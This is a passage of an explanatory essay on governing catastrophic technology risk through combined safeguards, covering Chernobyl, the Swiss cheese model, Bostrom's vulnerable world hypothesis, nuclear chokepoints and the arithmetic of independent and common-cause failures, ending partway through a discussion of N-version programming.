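# Mixed strategies for governing catastrophic technology risk: people, norms, institutions and technology

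## Catastrophic technology risk and the four components of a mixed strategy

A mixed strategy for governing dangerous technology deliberately combines four kinds of safeguard: people, norms, institutions and technology. (In game theory, the phrase means choosing actions at random.) Any of the four might have prevented the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. According to the psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, the operators triggered the explosion in the core by violating the plant's procedures and switching off one safety system after another. An operator could have refused to continue, managers could have enforced the procedures, and the safety systems might have shut the reactor down if the staff had left them running. Reason adds that the Soviet Union had no reporting culture, meaning no shared expectation that staff report errors and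 near misses, and that this lack contributed crucially to the disaster.

Catastrophic technology risk is the chance that the use, misuse or accidental failure of a technology kills or harms people on a national to global scale. Nuclear weapons, nuclear power, engineered pathogens and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) all carry this risk. Natural epidemics fall outside the definition, although some defences, such as vaccine stockpiles, work against both natural and engineered outbreaks.

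### Four routes to catastrophe

The safeguards that could stop a catastrophe depend a good deal on how it starts. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) sort man-made risks by how many people it takes to set them off and by what those people know and intend. They consider only extinction, a far narrower outcome, but their classification also applies to smaller catastrophes. Merging some of their classes gives four routes to catastrophe: accident, deliberate misuse, rivalry, and the combined effect of many small acts. These are much like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's types of vulnerability.

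In an accident, a small number of people cause harm that none of them intended. For example, a pathogen might escape from a laboratory despite precautions, or a faulty warning system might lead a nuclear power to launch missiles in response to an attack that is not happening. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a separate class, "unseen risk", for cases where the people involved do not know that harm is possible. They think this is most plausible with unprecedented technologies. Deliberate misuse also takes few people, but they intend the damage, as when terrorists release an engineered virus.

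Rivalry between states or firms draws in many more. In war, the clearest example, each side harms the other as a means to something else, and both would often do better under a settlement that they fail to reach. Companies that skimp on safety testing to get ahead of one another do not want to harm anyone, but they face a similar problem, because a company that slows down alone may lose its market to one that does not.

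Many small acts can add up to harm without any conflict. People burned fossil fuels on a large scale for decades before they understood that this contributed to climate change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a latent risk. They call it a commons risk when people know about the damage but carry on because each of them bears only a little of it.

A single technology can reach catastrophe by several of these routes. Nuclear war, for example, could start by accident, after a false alarm, or through rivalry, when a conventional war escalates. Better sensors would help with false alarms but do little about escalation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend failsafe systems and careful operating routines for accidents, and cooperation through dedicated institutions or beneficial customs for conflict and commons risks. Restricting access to dangerous information may prevent many different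 attacks by small malicious groups. These differences suggest, but do not yet show, that no one kind of safeguard can cover every risk.

### The four components

A safeguard belongs to the people component when its success depends on who holds a post and what that person decides. Examples are the operator in a nuclear control room and the biologist who notices that an experiment is going wrong and stops it. In AI, companies use "red teams", groups of evaluators who search a model for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, warns that a red team's results depend on its composition, instructions and access. A team that finds nothing has therefore not shown that the risk is low. The component also covers how such people are selected and trained, and the risk that insiders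 will misuse their authorised access.

Norms are shared expectations about what people may do, maintained more by approval, shame and habit than by legal penalties. The reporting culture that Reason found missing in the Soviet Union is a norm of nuclear safety. An example in biology would be an expectation among life scientists that researchers withhold details that would help someone make a pathogen deadlier. A recent example in AI is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that came out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

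An institution is an organisation or a set of formal rules that can set duties, check compliance and impose consequences. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission does all of this for civilian nuclear power. A health authority with the legal power to order quarantine is a biological example. An AI example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam (2026), in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Members of Congress have also proposed mandatory federal rules, including independent audits and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam notes that these proposals have not yet become law.

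The technology component consists of devices, materials and software that block, detect or limit harm. Reactors, for example, have automatic shutdown systems. DNA synthesis screening flags dangerous genetic sequences in customers' orders before a supplier makes them. AI developers use content filters to check a model's inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues rate these filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but note that they need extra computing power and that some attacks still get past them.

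These boundaries blur. A professional code is a norm while only colleagues' disapproval backs it, and it becomes part of an institution once a licensing board can take away a member's right to practise. AI developers' safety policies are partway through this change. Since 2023, several companies have voluntarily published "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", which describe how they will test and control their most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe how California's act and the European Union's AI Act have since begun to turn some of these practices into legal duties.

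The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is harder to classify. Six American AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its contents as voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Like an institution, the accord sets duties and is acquiring a means of checking them, but it has no legal penalty of its own. For now it works as a norm with an auditor, and a signatory that broke it would risk embarrassment more than legal action.

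Some safeguards are designed to combine components. A two-person rule, for example, forbids anyone from handling a weapon or a dangerous pathogen alone. It is an institutional rule, but it works only if the second person is paying attention and willing to object. Asking how such a safeguard could fail is more useful than arguing over which component it belongs to.

### Lessig's four constraints

The four components adapt a scheme that the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig drew up for the internet. A judge, Frank Easterbrook, had told a conference that there was no more a "law of cyberspace" than a "law of the horse". Lessig (1999) replied in *The Law of the Horse* that the internet illustrates a general point about regulation, which is that law is only one of four constraints on behaviour. Law and norms both threaten punishment after the act, but a community rather than a government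 enforces norms. Markets constrain through price. "Architecture" is the physical world as people find it, including what others have built, such as a wall that constrains a snoop or a railway line that can keep two neighbourhoods apart. The online equivalent of architecture is software and hardware, which Lessig calls "code".

On this account, the regulation a person faces is the sum of the four effects, which may complement one another or compete. Lessig's example is the sale of pornography to children. In a shop, laws forbid the sale, norms make selling to children shameful, and the price puts some children off. All of this depends on a physical fact, that a child cannot easily hide being a child. Hardly anyone had reason to notice this dependence until the internet removed it. On the internet of 1999, website operators could not tell who was visiting, so even the same laws and norms would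 have achieved much less.

Counting people separately departs from Lessig. In his diagram, the person is the circle in the middle, and the four constraints press on it. His book *Code*, in a passage that *What things regulate?* quotes, calls this figure a "pathetic dot". The diagram suits a theory of how to change behaviour, but it leaves little room for the operator who sees something that no rule or device was designed to handle. The best grounds for counting people separately come from Reason, who discusses organisations that run hazardous operations with unusually few accidents, such as nuclear aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. He counts people's adjustments to changing events among the most important safeguards in these organisations. Counting people separately does make the categories less tidy, because people also write the rules, uphold the norms and hold the keys.

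Markets, by contrast, fall under institutions in the scheme used here. One reason comes from Lessig himself, who observes that property and contract law constitute markets and that norms limit what anyone may sell in them. When a market does protect the public, it usually does so through formal rules, as when the law makes a company liable for accidents and its insurer then charges more for careless practice. But prices can also push against safety without any institution intending it, and a reader who looks for market pressure only among the safeguards will miss this. The scheme counts that pressure among the sources of risk, as rivalry between firms.

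Technology, finally, is wider than Lessig's architecture. His constraint acts on conduct. A vaccine stockpile constrains nobody, but it limits how many people die.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

A layer is one or more safeguards that a harmful event must get past. Defence in depth means using several layers so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) adopts the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, in which layers must be independent and redundant so that operators never rely exclusively on one, however robust it is. The commission's layers include access controls, physical barriers and emergency response measures.

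Ee and colleagues illustrate the need with an accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. A B-52 bomber broke up in flight and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and only the last, a low-voltage switch, prevented detonation. Anyone who had judged the bomb's safety by its number of safeguards would have overestimated it.

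Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of defence in depth. Each layer of defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns; some are people, such as pilots and control-room operators; others are procedures and administrative controls. The holes continually open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through. Norms are not among these slices, but Reason's argument includes them as the reporting culture through which an organisation learns where its holes are.

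Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures, also called active errors, are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system: slips, lapses, mistakes and violations of procedure. Their effect is direct and usually short-lived. The Chernobyl operators' decision to switch off safety systems was an active failure. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, managers and the writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. Some, such as understaffing and fatigue, provoke errors. Others are lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues divide the same theory into four levels: unsafe acts, their preconditions, supervision and organisational influences.

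The distinction matters for policy because it is often hard to foresee what form the next active failure will take, but an organisation can look for latent conditions and repair them before anything happens. It is also a argument against the habit of ending an inquiry at the last person who touched the controls. Reason cites a finding from aviation maintenance that investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. Punishing people for those lapses would not have made aircraft safer, and might well have taught staff to keep quiet about them.

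The model is only a picture, so it does not give the probability that the holes line up, which depends on whether they move independently or together. It also suits some kinds of harm better than others. Bengio and colleagues think that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks, such as labour-market disruption, which build up across a society without any single event for a layer to stop.

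### Prevention, response and resilience

Layers differ in when they act as well as what they consist of. For Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to occur, response makes it less likely to become global, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in human extinction. When applied to catastrophes of every size, resilience means, more broadly, a society's capacity to keep functioning despite the damage and to recover from it.

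For an engineered virus, DNA synthesis screening is prevention, since it may stop the attacker from obtaining the material. Early detection networks, contact tracing and quarantine are response. Stores of food and medical equipment, and staff who can keep hospitals and power stations running, provide resilience. The three overlap in practice, and writers divide them differently. Bengio and colleagues list DNA synthesis screening as a resilience measure because their definition of resilience includes resisting shocks as well as absorbing, recovering from and adapting to them.

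How much each stage can help depends on the hazard. An epidemic grows through many small steps, so there are many chances to interrupt it, and the early ones are the most valuable. A nuclear war can go from a decision by a few people to enormous damage in very few steps. That leaves few chances to respond, so prevention and resilience matter more. All four components can act at any stage. For example, an institution may license a laboratory, order a quarantine or pay for the stockpile.

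The first remaining question is whether a single component would be enough if it were made strong enough. Some AI safety researchers look for one extremely dependable technique, as if that might be enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this the "unitary model" and rejects it in favour of defence in depth, arguing that no single technique guarantees sufficiently high safety. The second question is when a combination protects better than its best component. Extra layers cost money and require attention, people may become less careful when they have them, and at Goldsboro a single accident disabled three of four safety mechanisms.

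## Whether one component could be enough

If one component could manage catastrophic risk alone, a society could put all its money and attention there. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom comes close to testing this idea by taking possible remedies for dangerous technology one at a time and asking which kinds of catastrophe each would prevent. Most of the remedies fit under one or two of the headings people, norms, institutions and technology, although he does not sort them that way. Most also leave large gaps in protection.

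### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

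Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for three features of the present world. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, even ones that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

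He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom's types of vulnerability correspond roughly to misuse, rivalry, many small acts and accident. In type 1, destruction becomes too easy. His example is "easy nukes", an alternative history in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No single person could destroy civilisation this way, but among billions of people, hundreds would probably be willing to destroy a city. A technology that is harder to use can also create this type of vulnerability if each use does more damage. Most cities would probably survive if five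 semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation probably would not survive if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release.

In Bostrom's type 2a, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. His example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because its enemy could not find all its submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Each side would then have had reason to attack for fear that the other was about to.

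In Type 2b, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. The example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive that emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

Type 0 is a hidden danger that makes unintended devastation the default result of a discovery. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists' analysis puts the chance of this at practically zero, but such analysis can be wrong. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) says the unexpected fallout caused many deaths, though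 the exact number is disputed. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations correctly ruled this out.

### Remedies and the gaps they leave

Giving up technological development altogether would prevent all four types, but it would require people everywhere to stop inventing. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as enriching uranium with lasers, and developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. These measures can give people more time to prepare for any danger they foresee. They do not help with a type 0 danger that nobody has noticed, or with a lasting vulnerability where defence is much harder than attack.

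Bostrom suggests that changing what people want, so that half as many want destruction, might cut type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, even though the threat comes from those few people. This illustrative estimate reflects how little anyone knows about the next dangerous technology. Suppose a new invention lets an average person kill at least a million people. Bostrom thinks the number is roughly as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is then equally uncertain, and is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Statisticians call this a uniform prior over orders of magnitude.

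Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, wants destruction and can obtain the technology. Devastation follows if it takes 8,000 attackers or fewer. Halving the group to 4,000 prevents this only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000. That range covers 0.3 of the 3.9 orders of magnitude between 1 and 8,000, so if each order of magnitude is equally likely, the risk falls by 0.3/3.9, or about 8%. For a group of N people, halving it reduces the risk by log 2/log N, which is 10% for a thousand people and 5% for a million. If instead every number of attackers up to 8,000 were equally likely, halving the group would halve the risk. Changing preferences would therefore reduce the risk more than Bostrom expects if a real attack would need thousands of participants.

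The prospects are better for type 2a, where more peaceful attitudes in a few powerful states could make a great difference. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. For type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some share of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of 1%, or even less, would be enough for half the world to do so. If a great increase in altruism raised that threshold from 1% to 2%, it would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2% of income. He acknowledges that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than they now give to charity.

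Limiting information can delay a type 1 threat, but Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap". His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish related work. If nukes were easy to make, Szilard could not convince them without explaining the danger, and each explanation would spread the secret. Even if everyone who knew kept quiet, someone else would eventually make the same discovery. Secrecy also does little against type 2 threats, because states already know how to build the weapons and drivers already know how to burn petrol.

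Restricting materials works against type 1 only if at least one essential ingredient is less common than, say, glass, and it does not stop a state that already has the material. Deterrence can restrain people who fear punishment, including many polluters in type 2b, but some of the apocalyptic residual would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught. Deterrence fails in type 2a because an attacker can strike without suffering retaliation. Caution helps most with type 0, where a careful scientist might find the hidden danger, but only if less careful people do not then go ahead. One actor's caution does little about type 2a and practically nothing about types 1 and 2b.

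### Policing and global governance

That leaves surveillance and global governance. Bostrom argues that to stop a type 1 attack, a state would have to watch its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing one. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and passes suspicious activity to human officers, who can send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

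Such surveillance could also help a state enforce environmental rules, but addressing type 2b requires enough states to agree on the rules, which surveillance cannot bring about. It might make type 2a worse, because governments with greater control over their own people can also fight larger wars.

An effective world authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to verify that they had done so. It could also compel every state to cut emissions, or to police its own population if a single malicious person could start a pandemic.

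Bostrom concludes that preventive policing alone could stabilise some vulnerabilities, global governance alone could stabilise others, and some would require both. He thinks the two together would be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities. Type 0 remains difficult by definition, because even perfectly coordinated leaders would decide to go ahead with the technology.

Even Bostrom's panopticon is far from a case for a single component. It combines technology with institutions and depends on the officers who operate it, so he adds software and human supervisors to watch them. His general remedies are all forms of prevention, and he recommends disease monitoring, public health capacity and better air filters only as partial measures.

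Bostrom concedes that surveillance and world government could be very dangerous. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its views on everyone else, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government would give the world order a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

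Writing on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan described how rivalry between states guards against such an outcome. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders finds successors who share its beliefs. While freer countries exist, the regime has to expose those successors to outside influences or fall dangerously behind. A world government would remove that pressure. Caplan later warned, also on Econlib (2008), that uniting the world against catastrophe could be a greater threat than the catastrophe itself, but added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

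In reply to worries about surveillance, Bostrom argues that states could build a system like the panopticon in advance and leave most of it unused, since building it would take many years and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who gained control. Requiring several independent parties to approve each use would reduce the risk, and building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. The argument is plausible but speculative, and Bostrom leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work.

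In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) explores a similar idea, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would have to suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He is hopeful because most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so there are obvious improvements to try. But he has not designed such a system, and he is extremely uneasy that all technological solutions transfer power to the people who build them.

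In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković fears that surveillance would create more of the people it is meant to stop. He names this danger after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who suffers under China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. If so, heavier policing could create more radicals, which could lead to still heavier policing. His main illustration is fictional, and he doesn't estimate how many real attackers have such a history. Under Bostrom's prior, even doubling the number of such people would raise type 1 risk only about as much as halving their number would lower it. But this increase would add to the other dangers of surveillance, and Ćirković argues that deradicalising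 even some of these people would gain time.

### Whether the world is vulnerable

All this matters less if there are no black balls. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that nobody had shown him data in which small groups grow more destructive over time. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of weapons rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Per dollar, nuclear weapons are about as lethal as an AK-47, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

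This objection is fair against anyone who says the world is already becoming more vulnerable in this way, but weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns inventions nobody has made yet. Nielsen illustrates the difference with an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and their records would show no rise in fire damage. Once they understood enough chemistry to start one, it could spread across the planet. Nielsen has only done basic checks on the chemistry, but the example shows that a vulnerability can appear without any earlier trend.

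The same feature makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Nielsen points out that it covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore, so people can only judge it more or less plausible. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He held something like this view for most of his life but now doubts it.

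Hanson thinks this kind of uncertainty calls for restraint. He worries that unlikely but extreme scenarios will lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". For every extreme scenario that favours more governance, there may be one that favours less, and Bostrom looks mainly for the first kind. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson describes a danger he had missed, a world government that is competent but has bad values. The published version of Bostrom's paper acknowledges the main dangers of world government but does not weigh them. Hanson's objection therefore counts against using the paper as a case for world government, a use Bostrom disclaims.

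A related dispute is whether surveillance would be necessary even if a type 1 technology appeared. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew the objection that it criticises Bostrom for recommending measures he only analyses. Its author replied that good vaccines or protective equipment could also stop an engineered pandemic, and that a state might misuse its surveillance without preventing anything. A commenter answered that a type 1 technology devastates civilisation by default, so Bostrom's definition already assumes that masks and vaccines will not be enough. That is logically correct, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the definition. Whether vaccines can arrive in time to stop a real pathogen is a practical question, and if they are cheap and fast, the pathogen might never have been a type 1 threat.

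Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn because it treats invention as a series of random draws. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He thinks a rough map would be enough, just as a mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part if he understands how the main groups of parts work together. Bostrom partly anticipates this idea when he imagines balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. A map would help people choose which research to avoid, but it could also show attackers where to look. Ćirković offers both proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework rather than a refutation.

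### The case for a chokepoint

A more modest hope is that one component might be enough for one technology. Nuclear weapons are the best example, because nobody can make one without several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Other parts of the task can be surprisingly easy. Nielsen quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who thought that a crude bomb with a better than even chance of destroying the World Trade Center in New York would take about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide powder, some high explosives and a few things from a hardware store.

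An attacker needs all of these ingredients, so the chance of building a bomb cannot exceed the chance of obtaining the fissile material. If good security reduced that chance to one in a million, it would matter far less how many people wanted a bomb or knew how to design one. A chokepoint also makes responsibility clear, because an agency that is responsible for every kilogram cannot excuse a loss by saying it expected another safeguard to work. The historical record is encouraging too. Bostrom notes that only nine states had nuclear weapons as of 2018, partly thanks to treaties and other efforts to prevent their spread, and that experts do not believe any non-state group has ever had one.

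But physics only makes the material hard to produce. Once it exists, guards have to protect it, and one of them could help steal it. Someone has to measure and record the stock, or a theft may go unnoticed. Governments have to punish theft, and international inspectors have to check that governments are not secretly diverting material. Scientists and officials also have to regard the spread of nuclear weapons as unacceptable, or they may help a foreign programme. The one-in-a-million chance would therefore depend on people, norms, institutions and technology together. A government can use a chokepoint to decide where to concentrate its safeguards, but it still needs more than one kind.

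Guarding nuclear material also does little about the states that already hold it. The superpowers together had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and protecting plutonium from thieves did not make a war between them less likely. The wrong people can even take over a strict system of control. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup attempt against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases, the devices for authorising a launch.

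New technology can also weaken a chokepoint. Bostrom opposes work on laser enrichment because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would make weapons material easier to produce. Nielsen worries about a broader version of this problem in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where he argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is the raw power it would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies.

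Biology has no chokepoint as good as fissile material. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that customers do not need their own synthesis machines. The United States already vets staff who work with dangerous pathogens, but he says that attackers can look for a country with laxer rules, and that existing controls still focus on biological samples although information and technology are increasingly the greater concern. Stock checks can reveal missing plutonium, but they cannot detect the copying of a genetic sequence, because the original stays in place.

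## What several layers add up to: independent and shared failures

If no single safeguard is reliable enough, a society has to combine several. Their combined protection depends on whether one working safeguard is enough to stop the harm and whether the safeguards tend to fail at the same time. The failure rates in the examples below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Backups and chains

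Suppose that a harmful event has to get past several layers, any one of which can stop it. Suppose also that the layers fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that another fails. If each layer fails 10% of the time, one event in ten gets past the first layer, one in a hundred also gets past the second, and one in 10,000 gets past all four. For layers with failure chances p₁ to pₙ,

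chance that all fail = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Four layers therefore cut a 10% risk to 0.01%. This multiplication is a large part of the case for defence in depth, but few people do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to attacks on AI systems and includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Other safeguards form a chain in which every link has to work. To contain an outbreak, a doctor may have to notice an unusual illness, a laboratory to identify it, a government to order a quarantine and the public to comply. If each step fails 10% of the time, all four succeed only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. Containment fails in the other 34% of cases:

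chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Most real systems contain both backups, which make them safer, and indispensable steps, each of which makes them less reliable. Suppose a chain has four indispensable steps that each fail 10% of the time. If each step had an independent backup that also failed 10% of the time, each step would fail 1% of the time and the whole chain about 3.9%.

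Two safeguards can back each other up against one kind of failure while making another kind more likely. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system that ran two separate programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. If each program wrongly judged whether a train could proceed 10% of the time, independently, both would be wrong only 1% of the time, but they would disagree and stop the trains 18% of the time.

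Independence matters most for backups. If four backups each fail 10% of the time, they would all fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided. Coinciding failures would help in a chain, which breaks when any link fails, because four links with the same failure rate would break it 10% of the time instead of 34%.

### The beta-factor model

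Engineers have a simple way to allow for common-cause failure, in which one event or condition defeats several safeguards at once. The beta-factor model divides each layer's failure chance, p, into two parts. A fraction β of it comes from a shared cause that defeats every layer. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect only that layer. All n layers fail if the shared cause strikes, which has a chance of βp, or if each fails for its own reasons, which has a chance of ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. Adding the two gives

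P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The sum double-counts the rare cases in which both happen, but the error is negligible here. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.01 and each separate part is 0.09. The chance that two layers both fail is then 0.01 + 0.09², or 1.81%. The table gives the results for more layers and for β = 0.05.

| Number of layers | Fully independent | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
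| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.40% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 0.50% |

With β = 0.1, four layers fail about a hundred times as often as they would if they were independent. Further layers hardly help, because the risk can never fall below βp, which is 1%. Adding a third layer to two reduces the risk more than halving β does, but once there are three or more, making them more independent by halving β reduces it much more than adding another.

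Making each layer more reliable also helps, but only if it makes shared failures less likely. Suppose testing halves each layer's chance of failure to 5% by removing only faults the layers do not share. The chance of a shared failure is still 1%, so β doubles to 0.2, and all four layers still fail together 1.00% of the time.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, likewise warns that even a small chance of a common-cause failure can account for most of the chance that two reliable barriers both fail. Engineers can make common-cause failures less likely by giving the barriers different power sources and signal paths, or by having them measure different physical quantities. A very reliable barrier may add little protection if it shares its main weakness with an existing one.

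The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group, whereas a real one may disable only two pumps out of three. In a handbook for assessing reactor accidents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says plant operators have mostly replaced it with models that distinguish partial from total failures, although it remains useful when data are scarce. The NRC's own models use records of past failures to estimate how often an event disables exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

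Those records give some idea of how much separation and diversity help. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. It concluded that components in different units are less closely linked than duplicates inside one system. Diversity has limits too. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed in both electric and turbine-driven feedwater pumps because they had similar parts.

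The commission's models leave out common causes that affect different systems within a unit, which may understate the risk, according to its handbook. This omission matters more for a mixed strategy, whose layers may be as different as an export law and a software filter. Analysts have no comparable record of failures from which to estimate β for that pair, so they have to rely on judgement.

### Risk over many years

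A chance that looks small in one year can become large over a lifetime. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is r and each year is independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in t years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. Over 50 years, that is about 39% if r is 1% and about 5% if r is 0.1%.

Wrongly assuming independence also matters more when dangerous events recur. If such an event tests the four layers in the table once a year and the layers are fully independent, the chance that they all fail together at least once in 50 years is 0.5%. With β = 0.1, it is about 40%.

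The yearly risk need not stay the same. A society may learn from near misses, or a new technology may make attacks easier. Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the total risk over many years. If the true yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is 1%, but the risk over 50 years is about 32%, compared with 39% if the yearly risk were known to be 1%. This is because the years are not independent when they all share the same unknown rate.

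### Separate programmers, the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to get independent layers by having people work separately. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voting system accepts the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains that it was held back because writing every program several times was expensive. Cheap code from AI systems has revived interest in the method.

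Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

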